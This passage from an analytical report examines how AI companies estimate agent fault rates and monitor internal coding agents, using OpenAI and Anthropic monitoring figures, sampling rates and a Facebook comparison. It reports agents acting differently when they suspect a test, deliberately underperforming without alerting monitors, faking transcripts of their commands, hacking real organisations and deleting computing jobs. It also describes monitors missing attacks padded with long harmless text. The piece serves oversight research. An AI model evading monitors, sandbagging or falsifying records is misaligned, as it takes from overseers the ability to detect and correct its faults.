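The 96% figure also needs to be compared with how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that suspects a test in nearly every session, real or staged, can't use that suspicion to treat the two differently. Suppose an agent's work is faulty 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 4% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of staged tests, the measured fault rate will be about 1.1%. The true rate in ordinary sessions is 3.7% if the agent suspects a test in 10% of them, but only 1.3%,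 close to the measured rate, if it suspects a test in 90% of them.

How often researchers see an agent voice suspicion also depends on the task and on what they can read. In Ghosh's main study, a model remarked that the task looked like a test in only 1 of the 570 transcripts without a monitoring notice. But Ghosh could not see the models' private reasoning, so they may have suspected a test more often than they said.

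Staged tests are still useful for finding faults. If an agent cheats in one, the company has learned something even if the agent suspected a test. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues warn that a low CheatBench score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. Correct handling of a planted fault calls for the same caution, since an unusual file or an oddly convenient opportunity may have led the agent to suspect a test.

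To measure the fault rate in ordinary work, the company still needs to check a secret random sample of finished outputs, which contain no signs of staging for the agent to recognise. It can also use this sample to judge its staged tests, by matching staged and real tasks of the same type and difficulty, having reviewers apply the same standard to both, and comparing the fault rates. If the staged tasks have a fault rate of 1% and the real ones 3%, the company should not use the staged tests to estimate how often its agents fail.

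## What do published oversight figures show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how they monitor the AI agents that work inside their own companies. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know what the company counted, out of what total, how it picked the cases and how good the check was, but the companies rarely publish all four.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

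In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and covered more than 99.9% of the coding traffic. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

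These figures show that an automated monitor checked nearly all of this traffic and that roughly one session in 10,000 to 100,000 went to people for review. They don't give an error rate, because many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI staff provoking misbehaviour to test the system, and the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real work.

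The lack of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor can detect scheming. If it catches half of all scheming sessions, five such sessions would have a 97% chance of triggering at least one alert. But there would be a 37% chance of no alerts even from 100 scheming sessions if it catches only one in a hundred. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, but the company notes that this test was easier than real work in several respects.

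The monitor's agreement with employees' reports is also weak evidence. GovAI objects that this agreement shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, the same problem that makes capture-recapture estimates too optimistic. The evidence is weaker still if there were few reports. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor flagged them all, its catch rate for such cases could still be as low as 74%. With 100 reports, all flagged, the lower limit would be 97%, but only for the kind of case that employees notice.

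One of the monitor's developers, asked about attacks designed to evade it, replied that an agent would first have to think of the attack, and that the monitor should detect this because the models' written reasoning was still easy to read. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each session. The developer's argument was reasonable in March but has become weaker. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI's later model Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning, and when told to underperform on purpose, it can do so without alerting even monitors built to detect this.

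The coverage figure applied only to coding traffic. OpenAI did not run its monitors of written reasoning on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident, so the monitors missed it. The company later extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Coverage is also weak evidence that the records are accurate. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity in that incident was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their commands and results.

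### What GovAI wants companies to report

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works, and recommends that companies:

1. Report what fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks, meaning transcripts written to contain harmful actions, the monitoring pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate.
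4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Outsiders could use the first three figures to estimate what share of attacks a company catches. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity, its pipeline sends 80% of the attacks in that activity to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 75% of those. The company then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% of attacks, assuming agents are no more likely to attack where they aren't monitored.

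The fourth recommendation should also cover the time until somebody stops the agent. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after the review began.

None of the five recommendations is to review a random sample of real, unflagged sessions. That omission makes sense for sabotage, which may be so rare that no sample of practical size would contain a case. But a company still needs such a sample to measure how often its agents make ordinary mistakes.

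### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic publishes more detail about its coverage. The table shows how much of the company's internal traffic its monitors read in mid-2026, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An output is a single model response, and a session can contain hundreds.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share of outputs read |
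|---|---|---:|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | The output alone | 100% |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The output alone | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The output and what led up to it | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The output and what led up to it | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | The output and what led up to it | 0.02%, inconsistently |

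At these rates, the monitor is more likely to read part of a long session than any single output in it. If it reads each output with a probability of 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one in a session of 100. At 25%, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one in a session of ten. Still, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

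These rates are known inclusion probabilities for machine review only. People see an output only if the monitor flags it and a second stage keeps the flag. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that this second stage discards 95% of the flags from one of its monitors. The company tested the stage by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the pipeline. With five transcripts, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted many computing jobs, but neither reached a reviewer through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks the second stage was probably screening for more dangerous behaviour.

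For important uses of AI graders, such as monitoring during training, Anthropic researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts to look for misses. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that don't depend on a model's score, and "did not observe many important false negatives". This is the right kind of check, but the update doesn't state how many transcripts they drew at random or how many misses they found. If the random part contained 300 transcripts with no misses, the rule of three would put the share of transcripts with a missed fault below 1%, but with only 30 transcripts and no misses, the limit would be about 10%.

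The shares that people review are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, almost the same as the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week. Yet Pistillo and colleagues put the share at 0.001% to 0.01% for OpenAI and at 0.0001% or less for Anthropic, at least a tenfold difference. The shares differ because OpenAI's total is tens of millions of sessions over five months, while Anthropic's implied total is 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Neither share measures whether the reviewers read the right cases.

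### When no flags means no information

An agent at Anthropic deleted many jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's logging and automated monitoring did not cover the employee who had started the work or the additional agents that the first agent launched. According to the commentary on the August report, people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

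A control can also fail in a way that leaves no record of the failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped filters from blocking dangerous biology requests and from recording what they would have flagged. For nearly a year, a count of flags from this traffic would have been zero whatever the contractors asked. Anthropic later had a model reread the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from people testing the safeguards, and the company found no concerning misuse in those 62. This review is much better evidence than the absence of flags, but it still depends on how many dangerous conversations the model missed.

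Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), raises a similar objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal widespread misbehaviour. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and in three incidents they hacked real organisations' systems. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's incident. According to The Next Web, one incident from January came to light only in August. A monthly report for January would therefore have listed no such incident, so a company should revise its past figures when it finds older cases.

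### A comparison among flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared Claude Code's auto mode with manual approval of its commands, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

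Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. That may be true, but these percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing them could mislead in either direction. The table shows three invented cases, each with 100,000 sessions per mode. In all three, 6.3% of flagged sessions are harmful in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode.

| Case | Mode | Flagged | Harmful and flagged | Harmful but not flagged | All harmful |
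|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Manual | 1,000 | 63 | 21 | 84 |
| A | Auto | 4,000 | 96 | 32 | 128 |
| B | Manual | 4,000 | 252 | 84 | 336 |
| B | Auto | 1,000 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| C | Manual | 1,000 | 63 | 21 | 84 |
| C | Auto | 1,000 | 24 | 96 | 120 |

In case A, auto mode causes more harm but looks safer because the pipeline flags many harmless auto mode sessions. This could happen if the pipeline flags sessions for dangerous commands that auto mode has already blocked. In case B, auto mode is about ten times as safe, and the published percentages understate its advantage.

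In case C, the pipeline flags the same number of sessions in each mode but misses most of the harm in auto mode. Longer sessions could cause this, and Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption. In tests of the company's internal monitor, which is a different system, the monitor caught 87% of one set of attacks, but only 32% when testers surrounded each attack with a very long stretch of harmless text. Anthropic notes that the test was unlike normal use, where the monitor reads a session at many points.

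To rule out cases A and C, Anthropic would have to publish the total number of sessions in each mode, the number flagged, and the results of grading a random sample of unflagged sessions. The sample could be large because a model does the grading. In case C, a sample of 50,000 unflagged sessions from each mode would contain about 11 harmful sessions in manual mode and 48 in auto mode. But if the grader wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless sessions as harmful, it would add about 50 false cases to each group, so people would have to check the sessions it marked.

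Even complete counts would not show that the mode caused the difference, because users may choose auto mode for safer tasks. Assigning the mode at random would solve this. The study of 1,053 paid testers avoids part of the problem by comparing people and auto mode on the same dangerous commands. It supports Anthropic's conclusion more directly, but doesn't show how often such commands occur in real work.

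### Facebook's two measures of hate speech

Social media companies faced the same problem earlier. In its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2020, Facebook said it had acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech and had found about 95% of them before any user reported them, a share it called the proactive rate. The report also gave Facebook's first figure for the prevalence of hate speech, which was 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views.

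Facebook's proactive rate is the share of removed hate speech that its software found before users reported it, so a rate of 95% does not mean that the company caught 95% of all hate speech. According to an estimate in an internal document that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, the company might act on as little as 3% to 5% of it. Both figures can be right. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, including 38 that its software found before anyone complained. The proactive rate is 38 ÷ 40 = 95%, but the company has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. If users then stop reporting posts, the proactive rate rises to 100% even though the software has not improved.

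Facebook estimates the prevalence of hate speech from a sample of all views, so the figure includes posts the company missed and gives more weight to widely seen ones. Prevalence can be low even with a low catch rate, if hate speech is rare or the platform shows it to few people. If an AI company reported what share of its known faults the monitor found first, that share could be mistaken for a catch rate, even though it leaves out faults nobody found. The equivalent of prevalence is the error rate in a random sample of all outputs.

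### What the rules require

Current AI laws focus on risk assessments and outside scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* summarises several of the main provisions, none of which, as summarised, requires a company to explain how it picked the cases behind an error rate. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

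Financial auditing is stricter on this point. Under the US standard for auditors of public companies, every item in the population should have a chance to be selected. Regulators in other fields also require tests of the checkers themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite airport screeners, who see images of fictitious weapons among real luggage, and medical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

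They propose a similar standard for AI companies, which now disclose such information voluntarily and choose their own metrics. Companies would report what share of deliberately planted flaws get past both monitors and human reviewers, and how long people take to review and fix what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues caution that planted flaws probably make detection look better than it is, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, so the proposal would fill a gap. The reported figures would measure how well companies catch faults but wouldn't show how many faults their agents produce.

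For outsiders to interpret an error rate, a report has to state:

- what counts as a fault, and whether the rate is per action, change or session;
- the total number of outputs in the period, and which outputs the company did not log or monitor;
- how the company picked the reviewed outputs, with the inclusion probabilities and the number that each filter removed;
- how many outputs reviewers judged, skipped and found faulty in each stratum, with staged tests counted separately;
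- who or what gave the verdicts, what they examined, and how often they miss faults or raise false alarms;
- how the company calculated the rate and its margin of error;
- which models and dates the rate covers, and whether the agents could predict which outputs somebody would check.
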